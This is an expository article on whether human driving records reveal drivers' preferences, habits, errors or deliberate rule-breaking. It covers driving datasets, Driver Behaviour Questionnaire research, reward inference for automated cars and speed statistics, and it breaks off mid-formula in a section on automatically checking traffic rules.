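# Human driving records as evidence of preferences, habits or rule-breaking

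## What a driving record contains and what it might show

Naturalistic driving data are recordings of everyday driving, made without instructions to the driver. Researchers collect them from inside cars, from above the road and from other vehicles. Developers of automated cars use them to train systems that drive as people do, and to infer what people value when they drive, such as how much time they would give up for a smoother or safer trip. This inference assumes that drivers mostly do what they want. They often do, but they also drive out of habit, make mistakes and break rules that they support, and the recordings include all of this.

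There are at least four possible explanations for a car recorded at 36 mph in a 30 mph zone. The driver may prefer 36 mph, and would choose it again while paying attention and knowing both the speed and the limit. The driver may be acting out of habit, having driven that street at about that speed for years. The driver may have misjudged the car's speed, the limit, or the time saved by going 6 mph faster. Or the driver may be knowingly breaking a rule he or she supports, and would object to a neighbour doing the same.

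What an automated car should learn from this driver depends on why the driver went 36. If the driver prefers that speed, there is at least a case for offering it, regardless of the law. If the driver misread the limit, a car that knows the limit and still drives at 36 has copied an error.

Drivers' own explanations give some support to each account. The AA's *Almost half of drivers admit speeding* (2025) reports a poll of about 10,500 members of the British motoring organisation. Of the drivers who admitted speeding, 44% said they had not been aware of their speed, 33% thought the limit too low, 30% mentioned empty roads and 4% were running late. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some drivers gave more than one reason, and the accounts can evidently mix in one person. Lack of awareness was particularly common in 20 and 30 mph zones. *Half of drivers break 30mph speed limits*, from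 the RAC, another motoring organisation, offers a possible explanation, which is that 30 mph roads carry few limit signs because street lights generally indicate the limit. "I wasn't aware" is also the easiest excuse to give, so the 44% may be too high. Most of the AA's respondents thought it acceptable and safe to drive up to 4 mph over the limit in a 30 mph zone, a margin that includes 34 mph but not 36.

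### Three ways of recording

Some studies put instruments in the driver's own car. *Data Acquisition System (DAS) and Installation*, a page that the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute wrote for volunteers in a large American study, describes equipment that runs whenever the car is running. Four video cameras cover the road ahead, the driver's face, the driver's use of the dashboard, and the view to the rear and right. The equipment also includes a forward-facing radar and a link to the car's network, which supplies data on speed, throttle, turn signals and braking.

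Speed is easier to establish than the speed limit. The GPS unit used in the study *Turns and downturns in aging drivers* measures speed to within 0.1 metres per second, or less than a quarter of a mile per hour, so there is no real doubt that a car was doing 36 and not 30. Researchers using similar equipment for *Identifying and Predicting Cognitive Decline Using Multi-Modal Sensor Data* had to add the limit afterwards by matching GPS positions to road databases. This gives the limit listed for that stretch of road, which may not be the limit the driver had in mind.

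An instrumented car can follow one person for months, long enough to show whether driving at 36 on this street was a one-off. But drivers know about the cameras. In *The highD Dataset*, Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) compared the main recording methods and noted that such drivers may not behave quite naturally and may not represent drivers in general.

Cameras above the road, on drones or tall buildings, capture every vehicle on a stretch of a few hundred metres. Krajewski and colleagues flew drones beside German motorways, and they argue that this method disturbs drivers least, since a drone at 100 metres or higher is hardly visible from a passing car. Vehicles also cannot hide one another from an overhead camera. But each car crosses the picture in seconds, and nobody can identify the driver from that height. This protects privacy, though it means the recordings cannot show whether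 a driver does the same thing every day. Drones need calm, clear weather, and *Extraction and Assessment of Naturalistic Human Driving Trajectories* (2020) puts a usual recording at 10 to 20 minutes, the life of a battery. *DRIFT open dataset* (2025) covers a wider area, using several drones at once over connected roads in Daejeon, South Korea. Fixed roadside sensors can record around the clock, but Krajewski and colleagues warn that drivers may take them for enforcement cameras, which would distort a study of speeding.

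Test vehicles for automated driving carry cameras and lidar (laser range-finding), which also record the traffic around them. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes the data that Waymo, an automated-driving company, extracted from such recordings. The data include each road user's position, size, heading and velocity ten times a second, along with a map and the state of the traffic lights. There are gaps where something blocked the view or a road user moved out of range. Waymo also searched its recordings for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and other interactions, so a car driving at 36 mph on an empty street was less likely to be included.

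Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019) also point out, in *INTERACTION Dataset*, that sensors on vehicles may not record everything the surrounding drivers were reacting to. For example, the sensors may have missed a tailgater behind the car at 36.

### Beliefs, intentions and approval

None of these methods records what the driver believed, intended or approved of. Zhan and colleagues' footage, from drones and traffic cameras, includes a slight collision. A car turned right from a stop sign and hit another car that had right of way and was also turning right. The researchers suggest that the driver at the stop sign "might have predicted" that the other car was going straight. This is a sensible guess about what the driver believed, and whether the collision shows error or aggression depends on that belief. If the driver had expected the other car to give way, the same footage would show someone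 forcing a way in.

Video from inside the car helps a little, because it can show that a driver never glanced at the speedometer, though some drivers know their speed well enough by feel. VTTI's equipment does not record sound continuously, but it has a button that opens a 30-second voice channel. The button is meant for crashes, near-crashes and complaints such as another driver cutting in, so drivers probably wouldn't press it to explain why they were doing 36 on an ordinary drive. The equipment also includes an alcohol sensor, which cannot distinguish drink from hand sanitiser, or the driver from a passenger.

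Some developers now try to add the reasons that driving records lack. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a driving model that produces written reasoning, labels each stretch of recorded driving with a decision and its causes, and admits only causes that were already observable at the time. *CASCADE* (2026) warns that models increasingly generate such labels and that the results are hard to verify; it offers a set of clips labelled entirely by people as a reference. Human labels are surely better here, but the annotators still have to infer the driver's reasons from outside. They can say with some confidence that a car slowed because a pedestrian stepped out. When a car is travelling at 36 mph on a clear road, however, the recording may show no cause for that speed, and the label is then the annotator's guess about why the driver chose it.

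Researchers can also ask drivers about their behaviour. The National Academies' account of the American study lists the Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, which separates errors from deliberate violations, among the tests for its drivers.

### Preferences, habits and norms

A preference is what a driver would deliberately choose when informed and attentive, which may differ from what the driver does. A habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers without a fresh decision. A descriptive norm is what most drivers do, or what people believe most drivers do. An endorsed norm, which psychologists call an injunctive norm, is a standard that people think drivers ought to follow, whether or not they follow it themselves.

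Descriptive and endorsed norms can conflict in the same driver. In the RAC's *Drivers support wider use of average speed cameras on motorways*, the most common reason for breaking the motorway limit, at 39%, was following the example of other motorists. Yet 58% of the drivers surveyed favoured average speed cameras for enforcing limits of 60 and 70 mph, and these are harder to cheat than a camera at a single spot. Favouring them is not quite the same as supporting the limit, but it would be odd for a driver who simply prefers to travel at 80 mph.

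*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) draws a related distinction in economics between revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions, and normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. Economists usually treat the two as identical, which seems reasonable when a child chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla. The paper lists five conditions under which the two tend to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future.

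Their examples come from saving and investment, but several also apply to driving. On passive choice, they cite four companies that changed the default for their retirement plans. After six months, 25% to 43% of employees were enrolled when they had to opt in, compared with 86% to 96% when they had to opt out. Behaviour that depends this much on the default cannot be a good guide to what people want, and the speed of surrounding traffic may influence drivers in a similar way. Limited experience matters because people learn mostly from feedback. A driver who does 36 for years without a collision may learn little about the risk.

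People may break a rule they support because they give more weight to the present than to the future. Beshears and colleagues imagine an effort that costs 4 units and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, for a person who counts anything not immediate at half its value. While both are in the future, the effort is worth −2 + 3 = +1, so the person plans to make it. When the time comes, the cost counts in full, the effort is worth −4 + 3 = −1, and the person backs out. Such a person has two conflicting sets of revealed preferences. Similarly, a driver may resolve at breakfast to keep to 30 but be doing 36 by the second junction. A recording of the junction shows the speed but not the resolution.

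Beshears and colleagues do not conclude that behaviour is useless as evidence. They propose six partial remedies, none of them ideal:

- modelling the mistakes explicitly;
- making people choose without a default;
- giving more weight to choices made after long experience;
- averaging over many people;
- asking people what they want;
- giving more weight to people with relevant training.

Studying experienced drivers, or averaging the records of many drivers, may not reveal what drivers prefer. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, which suggests that people make fewer mistakes with experience, but experienced drivers have also had the most time to form habits. Averaging removes errors only if they cancel out. If most drivers overestimate the time they save by speeding, the average will contain that error too.

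Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, argues that the concepts of true preference and bias have no empirical grounding. He imagines a prize-winner who can take €100 for sure or an even chance of €250 or nothing. The gamble looks attractive if the winner thinks of it as a gain on top of what they had before, but less so if they think of it as risking €100 they already have. Sugden thinks it would be a mistake to ask which choice is the true one. Some drivers may similarly favour 30 when a survey mentions children and 36 when they are late. On Sugden's view, anyone who turns such conflicting choices into a consistent measure for public decisions is making a value judgement and should present it as one. This looks like a real difficulty for any attempt to infer a single preference from driving data. It is less of a problem for the simpler claim that a driver who misread a sign made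 a mistake, because that error is about a fact.

### Copying an act and inferring its purpose

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce recorded behaviour directly. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes its simplest form, in which the training data pair each situation with what the driver did in it. Training adjusts the system until its actions are close to the driver's. Most end-to-end driving systems, which learn the whole path from sensors to driving as one problem, still learn from human driving logs in this way, according to *DriveZero* (Wang, 2026). The method does not require knowing why the driver did 36. Its best-known weakness is that small errors carry the car into situations that no recorded driver was in, where the examples give little guidance and the errors compound.

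Reward inference uses recorded behaviour to find a reward function that would explain it. For driving, this is a formula that scores weighted features such as speed, comfort and distance to other cars. The analyst assumes that drivers more or less choose whatever scores best by their own weights, and searches for the weights that make the recorded driving look like a good choice. The technical name is inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward and produces behaviour.

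*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) describes weights fitted to driving records as the drivers' preferences. The researchers recorded pairs of people driving small vehicles next to each other. At each sampled instant, their planning software generated a set of possible paths, and they treated the path closest to what the driver did over the next three seconds as the driver's choice. They then fitted the weights to make these choices as likely as possible. To test whether "the preferences generalise across people", they refitted the model ten times, each time leaving out one pair and predicting that pair's choices. This is a sound test of prediction, but it cannot show that the weights are preferences, because people also share habits and misjudgements.

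Inferring a driver's purpose can be worth the extra risk because a purpose can apply in situations where the recorded act does not. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a parallel from economics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that economists could not predict the effects of a lower one from past behaviour alone. By estimating what car buyers wanted, they could simulate the effects of tax rates that Denmark had never tried. A driving system has the same problem on any road unlike those in its recordings.

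A reward inferred from driving records can be wrong. In Rawat and Rust's example, a reward inferred from city driving mixes up what drivers want with how city traffic behaves, so the car may do well in the city and fail in the country. They also question the method's assumption that people choose rationally. AlphaZero beats every human at chess, so people are evidently not perfect optimisers, and there has been relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who are not.

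Suppose a system infers from the recorded 36 mph on a 30 mph street that the driver values speed and cares little about the limit. It will apply the same weights in a 20 mph zone beside a school, and may well exceed 20. But if the driver thought the limit on the street was 40, the recording shows someone staying below what they believed was the limit. A car with the correct speed limits should then learn to keep to 30 on the street and 20 by the school.

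## Errors, lapses and violations in what drivers report

The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ) is probably the most widely used set of questions about how people drive. Drivers report how often they do certain things wrong, and the wording of most items makes clear whether the act was deliberate. The answers therefore give researchers evidence of intent, which no recording contains, as long as drivers know what they intended and are willing to admit it.

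James Reason, a psychologist who studied how people contribute to disasters, developed the questionnaire with colleagues in the late 1980s. Until then, research had concentrated on mistakes. As de Winter, Dodou and Stanton recount in *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* (2015), safety researchers were beginning to emphasise deliberate rule-breaking, which a theory of attention and memory could not explain.

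### The theory and the first surveys

Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990) argue in *Errors and violations on the roads* that errors and violations have different psychological origins. Errors and lapses come from the way a person processes information, so they are weak evidence of what the driver values. A driver may fail to carry out a good plan, for example by switching on the wipers instead of the headlights, or may carry out a bad one, for example by starting to overtake after misjudging the speed of an oncoming car.

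A violation is a deliberate departure from the practices "believed necessary" to operate a hazardous system safely. The driver may have seen everything, judged it correctly and remembered the rule. Reason and colleagues therefore looked to motives and social influences to explain violations, which might include being late, enjoying speed or expecting friends not to mind. According to *French validation of a new version of the DBQ*, better information can correct an error, but reducing violations requires changing attitudes.

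Drivers rate each item on a six-point scale from "never" to "nearly all the time". Meadows and Stradling (2000), in *Are women better drivers than men?*, give examples of each type:

- Lapses: "Try to pull away from the traffic lights in third gear"; "Forget where you left the car in the car park".
- Errors: "Underestimate the speed of an oncoming vehicle when overtaking"; failing to see a stop or give-way sign and narrowly avoiding a collision.
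- Violations: ignoring speed limits at night or in the early hours; crossing a junction "knowing that the traffic lights have already turned against you".

A few words, such as "fail to see" or "knowing that", often distinguish a reported error from a reported violation. A camera above the junction would record much the same thing whether the driver had missed the red light or ignored it.

Reason and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 520 drivers and applied factor analysis to the answers. Factor analysis identifies groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together from one person to the next. Researchers take each group as a sign of one underlying tendency, or factor. The calculation uses only the answers, so researchers name each factor afterwards by reading its questions.

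Reason and colleagues found three fairly robust factors in what drivers reported: violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. Reported violations declined with age, but errors did not. Men of all ages reported more violations than women. Women reported more harmless lapses, although the researchers noted that women might simply be more honest. These patterns give some support to the theory that violations are distinct from errors, because if violations were just another form of carelessness, one would expect both to follow the same pattern with age.

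In *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995) surveyed more than 1,600 drivers and found the same three types. A tendency to commit violations predicted a driver's accident liability, but tendencies to make errors or have lapses did not. *Aberrant driving behaviour* (Blockley and Hartley, 1995), an Australian replication with 135 drivers, also found three factors, but these were general errors, dangerous errors and dangerous violations. The replication therefore still separated violations from errors, but grouped errors and lapses differently.

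Factor analysis can show that people who admit to crossing on red also tend to admit to speeding. Because it groups people's answers rather than their acts, it cannot show that a particular driver doing 36 mph in a 30 mph zone was doing so on purpose.

### Ordinary, aggressive and unintended violations

The DBQ has no official scoring system, and researchers have divided it in various ways. Rowe, Roman and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring errors and violations on the road*, credit Lawton and colleagues (1997) with separating ordinary violations, such as speeding, from aggressive ones, such as sounding the horn to show anger. Ordinary violations usually gain the driver something, often time, while aggressive ones are directed at another person.

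De Winter and colleagues think that a model with two factors, errors and violations, is the easiest to interpret and the most general. Rowe and colleagues tested alternative models on 12,012 newly qualified British drivers. The best-fitting model had four specific factors (ordinary violations, aggressive violations, errors and slips) plus a general factor that influenced the answers to all 27 items.

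The general factor is hard to reconcile with the theory that errors and violations have separate causes. Across studies, reported errors and violations correlate at between .3 and .7, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Rowe and colleagues suggest several reasons. People who drive more have more chances to do both, hyperactive people may be both inattentive and impulsive, and some people may tend to choose the same part of the scale for every question. De Winter and colleagues found a correlation of .52 in one set of questionnaires, but they also cite driving simulator research in which errors and violations had a slight negative correlation. This suggests that much of the overlap comes from how people answer the questions rather than how they drive.

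The two-way division also obscures unintended violations, which the original 50-item questionnaire covered along with slips, lapses, mistakes and deliberate violations. An unintended violation is one the driver does not mean to commit, such as driving at 36 in a 30 zone without having noticed the sign. This is legally speeding, but it has the causes of an error in Reason's theory.

Later versions of the DBQ don't clearly cover drivers who speed without realising it. Sánchez-López, Fernández-Berrocal and colleagues (2026), in *Updating the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ)*, produced a Spanish version with 30 items, none of which is specifically about this. The English item on residential roads refers to "disregarding" the speed limit, which implies that the driver knew. Their Spanish translation is closer to "you have not respected the speed limit", and a driver who noticed the speedometer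 too late could truthfully agree with that. An item about give-way signs begins with the same Spanish words, yet it counts towards the errors score. Speeding on motorways and on residential roads had the highest averages of the violations, at 1.83 and 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 5. It is hard to know how much of this speeding was deliberate, given how many of the speeding drivers in the AA's poll said they had been unaware of their speed.

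Official records can also mix errors with violations. De Winter and colleagues show that police-recorded speeding declines with age, as self-reported violations do, but that offences involving signs and signals stay roughly constant after age 30. They think older drivers often commit these offences unintentionally, because their eyesight and ability to divide attention have declined. If so, a dataset that labels every breach of the law as a violation will include many errors, and their share will depend on the driver's age.

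Drivers' experience may also affect whether a reported behaviour is an error or a violation. Researchers usually score it as an ordinary violation when a driver pulls out of a junction so far that a driver with right of way has to stop. Among Rowe and colleagues' drivers, this item was not significantly associated with the other ordinary violations six months after the driving test, and was only weakly associated with them later. New drivers may be misjudging the gap more often than they are forcing their way in. The stop-sign collision in Zhan and colleagues' footage raised the same doubt.

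The Spanish revision otherwise supports the questionnaire. Sánchez-López and colleagues surveyed 2,292 drivers and found that the four-factor structure still fitted well after they added two items on using a phone at the wheel. Both items grouped with the ordinary violations. A single-factor model also fitted acceptably, though less well. Ordinary violations peaked at age 23 and aggressive ones at 39. Men reported more violations than women and, unusually, more errors.

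When 134 of the drivers answered again four weeks later, their scores were much more stable for ordinary and aggressive violations (.83 and .87, where 1 is perfect agreement) than for errors (.58). People seem to have a steadier idea of their violations than of their errors. The researchers did not compare any answers with recorded driving, and they recommend that future studies use simulators and official records of accidents and fines.

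### Accidents and honest answers

Researchers testing the DBQ have mostly examined whether it predicts accidents. In 2010, de Winter and Dodou combined earlier studies, which covered more than 45,000 respondents according to de Winter's summary, *Using driver behaviour to predict accidents*. They found that self-reported accidents correlated at .13 with violations and .10 with errors. In a 2015 update, de Winter and colleagues found correlations of .13 for violations (57,480 people in 67 samples) and .09 for errors (66,028 people in 56 samples).

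So errors predict accidents slightly, contrary to what Parker and colleagues found, but violations still look more important. De Winter and colleagues also analysed 975 new drivers, allowing for age, sex and mileage. When they put both scores into the same model and used drivers' ranks, violations had a weight of .22 and errors .03. *Adaptation and Validity of the Chinese Version of the Bicycle Rider Behaviour Questionnaire* reports a similar pattern among Chinese cyclists, with traffic violations the only one of four factors independently associated with past crashes.

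Anders af Wåhlberg, a traffic researcher, has argued with various co-authors that even these small correlations are largely artefacts, because the same person reports both the behaviour and the accidents. Drivers who want to look good will play down both more than candid drivers do, so the two reports will be correlated to some extent even if violations have no effect on accidents.

A fair amount of evidence supports this objection. *The effect of social desirability on self reported and recorded road traffic accidents* used a lie scale, a set of questions designed to catch people who give flattering answers. Drivers with higher lie scores reported fewer accidents, but their scores were not linked to their recorded accidents. In *Social desirability effects in driver behavior inventories*, af Wåhlberg gave several driving questionnaires to young drivers on an education programme and to a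 random group. Where a scale correlated with self-reported crashes, controlling for socially desirable answers removed more than half of its predictive power.

In *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents* (2011), af Wåhlberg, Dorn and Kline then compared the two kinds of accident data directly. Across four samples of private and professional drivers, the DBQ predicted only the accidents that drivers reported themselves. Af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman reanalysed the wider literature, including many unpublished results, in *The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor* (2015). They estimated that the true correlation between violations and accidents was below .07.

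The two camps debated the matter in the *Journal of Safety Research*, which published their *Commentaries and Responses* (2012). The main reply from de Winter and colleagues, which they set out in their 2015 paper, is that accidents are too rare to correlate strongly with anything. Two equally dangerous drivers may have one accident and none over three years, purely by luck. Suppose researchers could measure each driver's risk perfectly. The highest correlation they could then expect with actual accidents is

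r = √(m / (m + k))

where m is the average number of accidents per driver and k depends on how unevenly the risk is spread. De Winter and colleagues use k = 1, which describes a population where most drivers have a fairly low risk and a few have a very high one. Drivers typically report about 0.5 accidents each over three years, which gives a ceiling of .58. Official records contain about 0.16, which gives .37. One New Zealand study, *Dimensions of aberrant driving behaviour*, may illustrate the problem. All four DBQ factors were related to crashes in one sample and none in another, possibly because the second sample reported so few.

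Rarity probably accounts for only part of the gap. If self-reports correlate at .13 under a ceiling of .58, the correlation under a ceiling of .37 should be roughly .08. De Winter and colleagues found seven samples with recorded accidents, and the average correlation with violations was .04. That average does not mean very much, because the samples are few and unusual, including drivers of three-wheelers (.22) and people with an average age of 80 (−.18). A bigger problem for the rarity explanation is that af Wåhlberg, Dorn and Kline's samples had more recorded accidents than reported ones. This should have favoured the records, but the DBQ still failed to predict them.

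De Winter and colleagues also show that the correlations with accidents rise when researchers combine several surveys. For the 975 new drivers, adding up four surveys raised the correlation from .14 to .24 for violations and from .11 to .19 for errors. Combining surveys would have this effect if luck were hiding a real relationship, but it could also strengthen a false one, because a driver who is candid in one survey is probably candid in the next. Af Wåhlberg found that averaging did not improve prediction.

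Other evidence suggests that drivers do not change their answers much when other people are present. In *Social desirability and self-reported driving behaviours*, 228 students completed the DBQ in class and again at home two months later, and no item differed significantly between the two settings. However, people can also flatter themselves in private, so the answers could be biased in both settings.

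Af Wåhlberg seems to be right that shared bias inflates the link between DBQ scores and accidents, and it is not clear how much of the link would remain without that bias. This matters a great deal to anyone using the DBQ to pick out dangerous drivers, but less for deciding whether a recorded act was deliberate, which requires comparing what drivers say with how they drive.

### Recorded speed

Measured speed is a better test, because a driver's wish to look good cannot change an instrument's reading. De Winter and colleagues combined 20 samples totalling 6,353 people and found a correlation of .24 between reported violations and recorded speed. The correlation for errors was −.08, so people who reported more errors drove very slightly slower. Reason's theory predicts roughly this contrast, because drivers largely choose their speed.

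The correlation of .24 depends heavily on one study. Quimby and colleagues' 1999 study, which measured drivers' speeds unobtrusively on the road, supplied 5,047 of the 6,353 people and found a correlation of about .23. The remaining samples are small and vary widely. A statistical method that gives the small studies more weight produces .28. The result for errors comes from only 1,086 people in 16 samples, nine of which were tested in driving simulators.

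A correlation of .24 is also weak. It means that one measure accounts for about 6% (.24 squared) of the variation in the other. If both measures followed a bell curve, a driver in the top half for reported violations would have about a 58% chance of being in the faster half on the road, compared with 50% if the measures were unrelated.

Part of the weakness may come from measuring speed in general, since a fast driver on a fast road may be breaking no rule. Åberg and Wallén Warner instead recorded the share of time that 175 drivers spent above the limit. This share had a correlation of .43 with reported violations, which is about 18% of the variation, and close to zero with reported errors. This is only one study, but its measure is the closest to the case of driving at 36 in a 30 zone.

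The near-zero results for errors show that the errors scale is not just measuring speed. They do not show that it measures errors well, because missing a give-way sign need not affect a driver's speed. There are reasons to doubt the scale's accuracy. New drivers' accident risk falls sharply over the first few years as their skills improve, yet the errors they report stay about the same. De Winter and colleagues suggest that drivers forget their errors, or compare themselves with others of similar experience. Drivers also fail to notice many of their errors, so a driver who reports few may be either careful or unobservant.

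### Violations as evidence of preferences

For reward inference, the theory suggests treating errors and violations differently. Missing a give-way sign is poor evidence that a driver puts little value on giving way. If researchers could identify errors in a recording, they could leave them out when fitting a reward function, or model them as noise. Violations might be evidence of preferences, because the driver knew the rule and accepted some risk or chance of a fine in return for something else.

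The DBQ alone cannot do this sorting, because it scores how a person generally drives, while reward inference requires judgments about particular moments. A driver doing 36 is somewhat more likely to be doing so deliberately if they have a high violations score, but the correlations with speed are too weak to be certain. Identifying an error as it happens requires evidence from the drive itself.

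Even a deliberate violation may depend on a mistake. Meadows and Stradling report that high violators, drivers with the highest violations scores, tend to think an accident is less likely than other drivers do. Yet in a sample of 1,000 drivers, 25% of the high violators said they had run into another vehicle or off the road in the previous three years, compared with 15% of the rest. These are self-reports, so af Wåhlberg's objection applies. But if the difference is real, many of these drivers are choosing to break rules because they misjudge the risk. High violators also overestimate how many other drivers speed. Some might choose differently if they knew the true figures. If so, their driving does not show their preference.

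A driver who knowingly breaks a rule may not approve of breaking it. Meadows and Stradling's evidence on this is mixed. High violators are less likely to expect regret or disapproval from people close to them, and more likely to feel good at the time, which is consistent with approval. But they also think it would be harder to stop, and feel less in control of what they do. That sounds more like habit or temptation, as with the person in Beshears and colleagues' example who plans to make an effort and then backs out. Among drivers generally, 41% of women and 28% of men thought that disregarding the speed limit would be likely to make them feel sorry or guilty. Presumably some of them speed anyway. These answers don't show whether drivers think others should keep to the limit, which surveys of approval have to ask about directly.

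Driving records are most clearly misleading about preferences when a violation is aimed at another driver. One item in the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ) describes driving close to the car in front to make its driver speed up or move over. A recording would show only a short gap, and a reward function fitted to it would probably give little weight to distance from other cars. An automated car using those weights would follow every car closely, even in a queue. The original driver only wanted one car out of the way, and might well be angry if somebody else followed that closely.

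## How drivers behave when they are recorded

Recordings give rates of rule-breaking that do not depend on drivers' memory or honesty. They are less useful for judging whether a particular breach was deliberate, and they cover some drivers and roads much better than others.

### The main datasets

Seven sets of recordings come up repeatedly in research on driver behaviour and automated driving.

| Dataset | When and where | Method | Size | Who or what is missing |
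|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-Car study | 2003–04, Washington DC area | Instruments in cars | About 240 drivers, 2 million miles | Other regions; few low-mileage drivers |
| SHRP 2 | 2010–13, six US sites | Instruments in drivers' own cars | 3,545 participants, 5.5 million trips | People unwilling to be filmed |
| UDRIVE | 2012–17, Europe | Instruments in cars, lorries and scooters | About 200 vehicles | People unwilling to be filmed |
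| NGSIM | 2005–06, California and Atlanta | Cameras on tall buildings | 90 minutes on two motorways, plus two city streets | Drivers' identities; most times of day |
| highD | 2017–18, Germany | Drones | 16.5 hours, 110,000 vehicles | Drivers' identities; towns, night, bad weather |
| Waymo Open Motion | Released 2021, six US cities | Sensors on test vehicles | 570 hours in 20-second clips | Whole trips; uneventful driving |
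| nuPlan | Released 2021, three US cities and Singapore | Sensors on test vehicles | About 1,280 hours | Ordinary drivers at the wheel of the test vehicle |

SHRP 2, the second Strategic Highway Research Program, is a large American driving study, and VTTI described its equipment to the volunteers. *Crashing Left vs. Right* reports that 1,748 participants had at least one crash or near-crash during the study. Everyone who took part had agreed to drive with a camera pointing at their face, and the most reckless drivers were probably less willing to do this than others.

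Being filmed may also change how volunteers drive, though probably not for long. *Association of Photopic and Mesopic Contrast Sensitivity in older drivers*, which used similar equipment, cites earlier studies in which participants soon drove fairly typically and reported that the equipment did not unduly influence them. The second finding is self-reported, so it has the same weakness as DBQ answers. Still, few people could keep up their best behaviour for the one or two years that participants in the eyesight study were filmed.

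A bigger limitation may be that nobody watches most of the video. In the eyesight study, VTTI's analysts reviewed it when sensors detected a large change in speed or position, when a safety system such as anti-lock braking came on, or when the driver pressed a button. A car passing a 30 mph sign at a steady 36 mph would not trigger a review, so an analyst would have no particular reason to check whether the driver had looked at the sign.

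The other datasets include people who never volunteered, but record each of them for only a few seconds. If a driver follows too closely in one in twenty ten-second stretches, a ten-second clip has a 95% chance of showing this driver keeping a proper distance, although a half-hour trip would contain nine stretches of close following. Short clips can therefore give a reasonable estimate of how common close following is on a road, but they cannot show whether a few drivers do most of it.

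The nuPlan dataset, which the automated-driving company Motional released for testing planning software, records trained operators driving test vehicles. They presumably followed traffic rules more closely than most drivers do.

### Speeding, close following and incomplete stops

Roadside sensors give the best figures on speeding, because they measure everyone who passes. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) cover 598 million vehicles that passed 78 automatic counters in 2024. The American figures are much older. *National Traffic Speeds Survey III* (2018), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), measured speeds at about 720 sites in the summer of 2015.

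| Road and vehicles | Over the limit at all | More than 5 mph over | More than 10 mph over |
|---|---|---|---|
| British 30 mph roads, cars | 43% | not given | 4% |
| British motorways, cars | 44% | not given | 7% |
| US limited-access roads, all vehicles | 70.1% | 44.9% | 20.3% |
| US major arterials, all vehicles | 58.7% | 36.2% | 18.1% |
| US minor arterials and collectors, all vehicles | 60.3% | 36.7% | 18.6% |

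Both sets of figures describe free-flowing traffic, but the two agencies define it differently. The British department chose places without junctions, hills, sharp bends or speed cameras, and it expects speeding to be less common across the whole network. NHTSA included hills and curves, and counted a vehicle as free-flowing if it was more than five seconds behind the one in front. NHTSA's full report gives slightly lower shares than the summary, such as 68% on limited-access roads. The comparison between the countries is therefore rough, though the gap looks too large for definitions to explain all of it.

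How common speeding appears depends heavily on how far over the limit a driver must go to be counted. On British 30 mph roads, about nine in ten speeding cars were no more than 10 mph over, so a study that ignored anything less than 10 mph over the limit would miss nearly all of them. NHTSA's Motivations for Speeding project, which logged the speeds of volunteers' cars around Seattle and College Station, Texas, used that 10 mph threshold. The threshold is reasonable for studying dangerous driving, but a driver who did 36 mph in a 30 mph zone every day would not count as a speeder.

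Even in free-flowing traffic, drivers do not entirely choose their own speed. On British 30 mph roads, 42% of cars exceeded the limit during the day and 56% between 6pm and 5am. The department suggests that lighter traffic at night allows more speeding. If so, some of the drivers who kept to 30 mph during the day were held back by the car in front. Different people may also drive at night, and roadside counts are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

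Only 2% of articulated lorries exceeded their 60 mph limit on motorways, while 36% exceeded their 50 mph limit on single-carriageway roads. The law requires these lorries to carry a device that limits them to 56 mph, which can stop a driver from exceeding 60 mph but not 50 mph. Someone who fitted a reward function to the motorway records alone might conclude that lorry drivers care a great deal about obeying speed limits.

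The British statistics measure close following against the Highway Code's advice to leave at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front on faster roads. A quarter of cars left less than this, compared with 12% of articulated lorries. These figures cover only the left lane of motorways in England and Wales, and tailgating may be more common in the overtaking lanes.

Neither agency's speed survey measures incomplete stops, which are harder to count because researchers have to decide how slow a car must be before it has stopped. One set of computer-checkable motorway rules treats a vehicle as stationary at 0.01 metres per second or less. The GPS unit in *Turns and downturns in aging drivers* measured speed only to 0.1 metres per second, so it could not distinguish a stopped car from one creeping forward by that definition. A looser threshold would solve this problem but count some rolling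 stops as full ones. Researchers who publish a rate of incomplete stops therefore need to report the threshold they used.

### Checking traffic rules automatically

Researchers can check some traffic rules across thousands of recorded vehicles by writing the rules in temporal logic. This is ordinary logic with added operators for time, such as "always" or "at some point in the last three seconds". *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) does this for German motorways. It restates each rule from the relevant statutes and court decisions in precise language that a lawyer could check. It then defines the conditions the rule depends on, such as two vehicles being in the same lane, and combines them into a formula. Software uses the recorded positions and speeds to work out whether each condition holds at each moment, and so whether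 the vehicle obeyed the rule.

German law requires drivers to keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. The software's version of this rule requires a gap larger than a safe distance to any vehicle ahead in the same lane. If the other vehicle has just cut in, the driver has three seconds to restore the gap. Without this exception, the software would count short gaps created by someone else as violations by the driver.

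The safe distance is

d = v²/(2b) − u²/(2c) + vt

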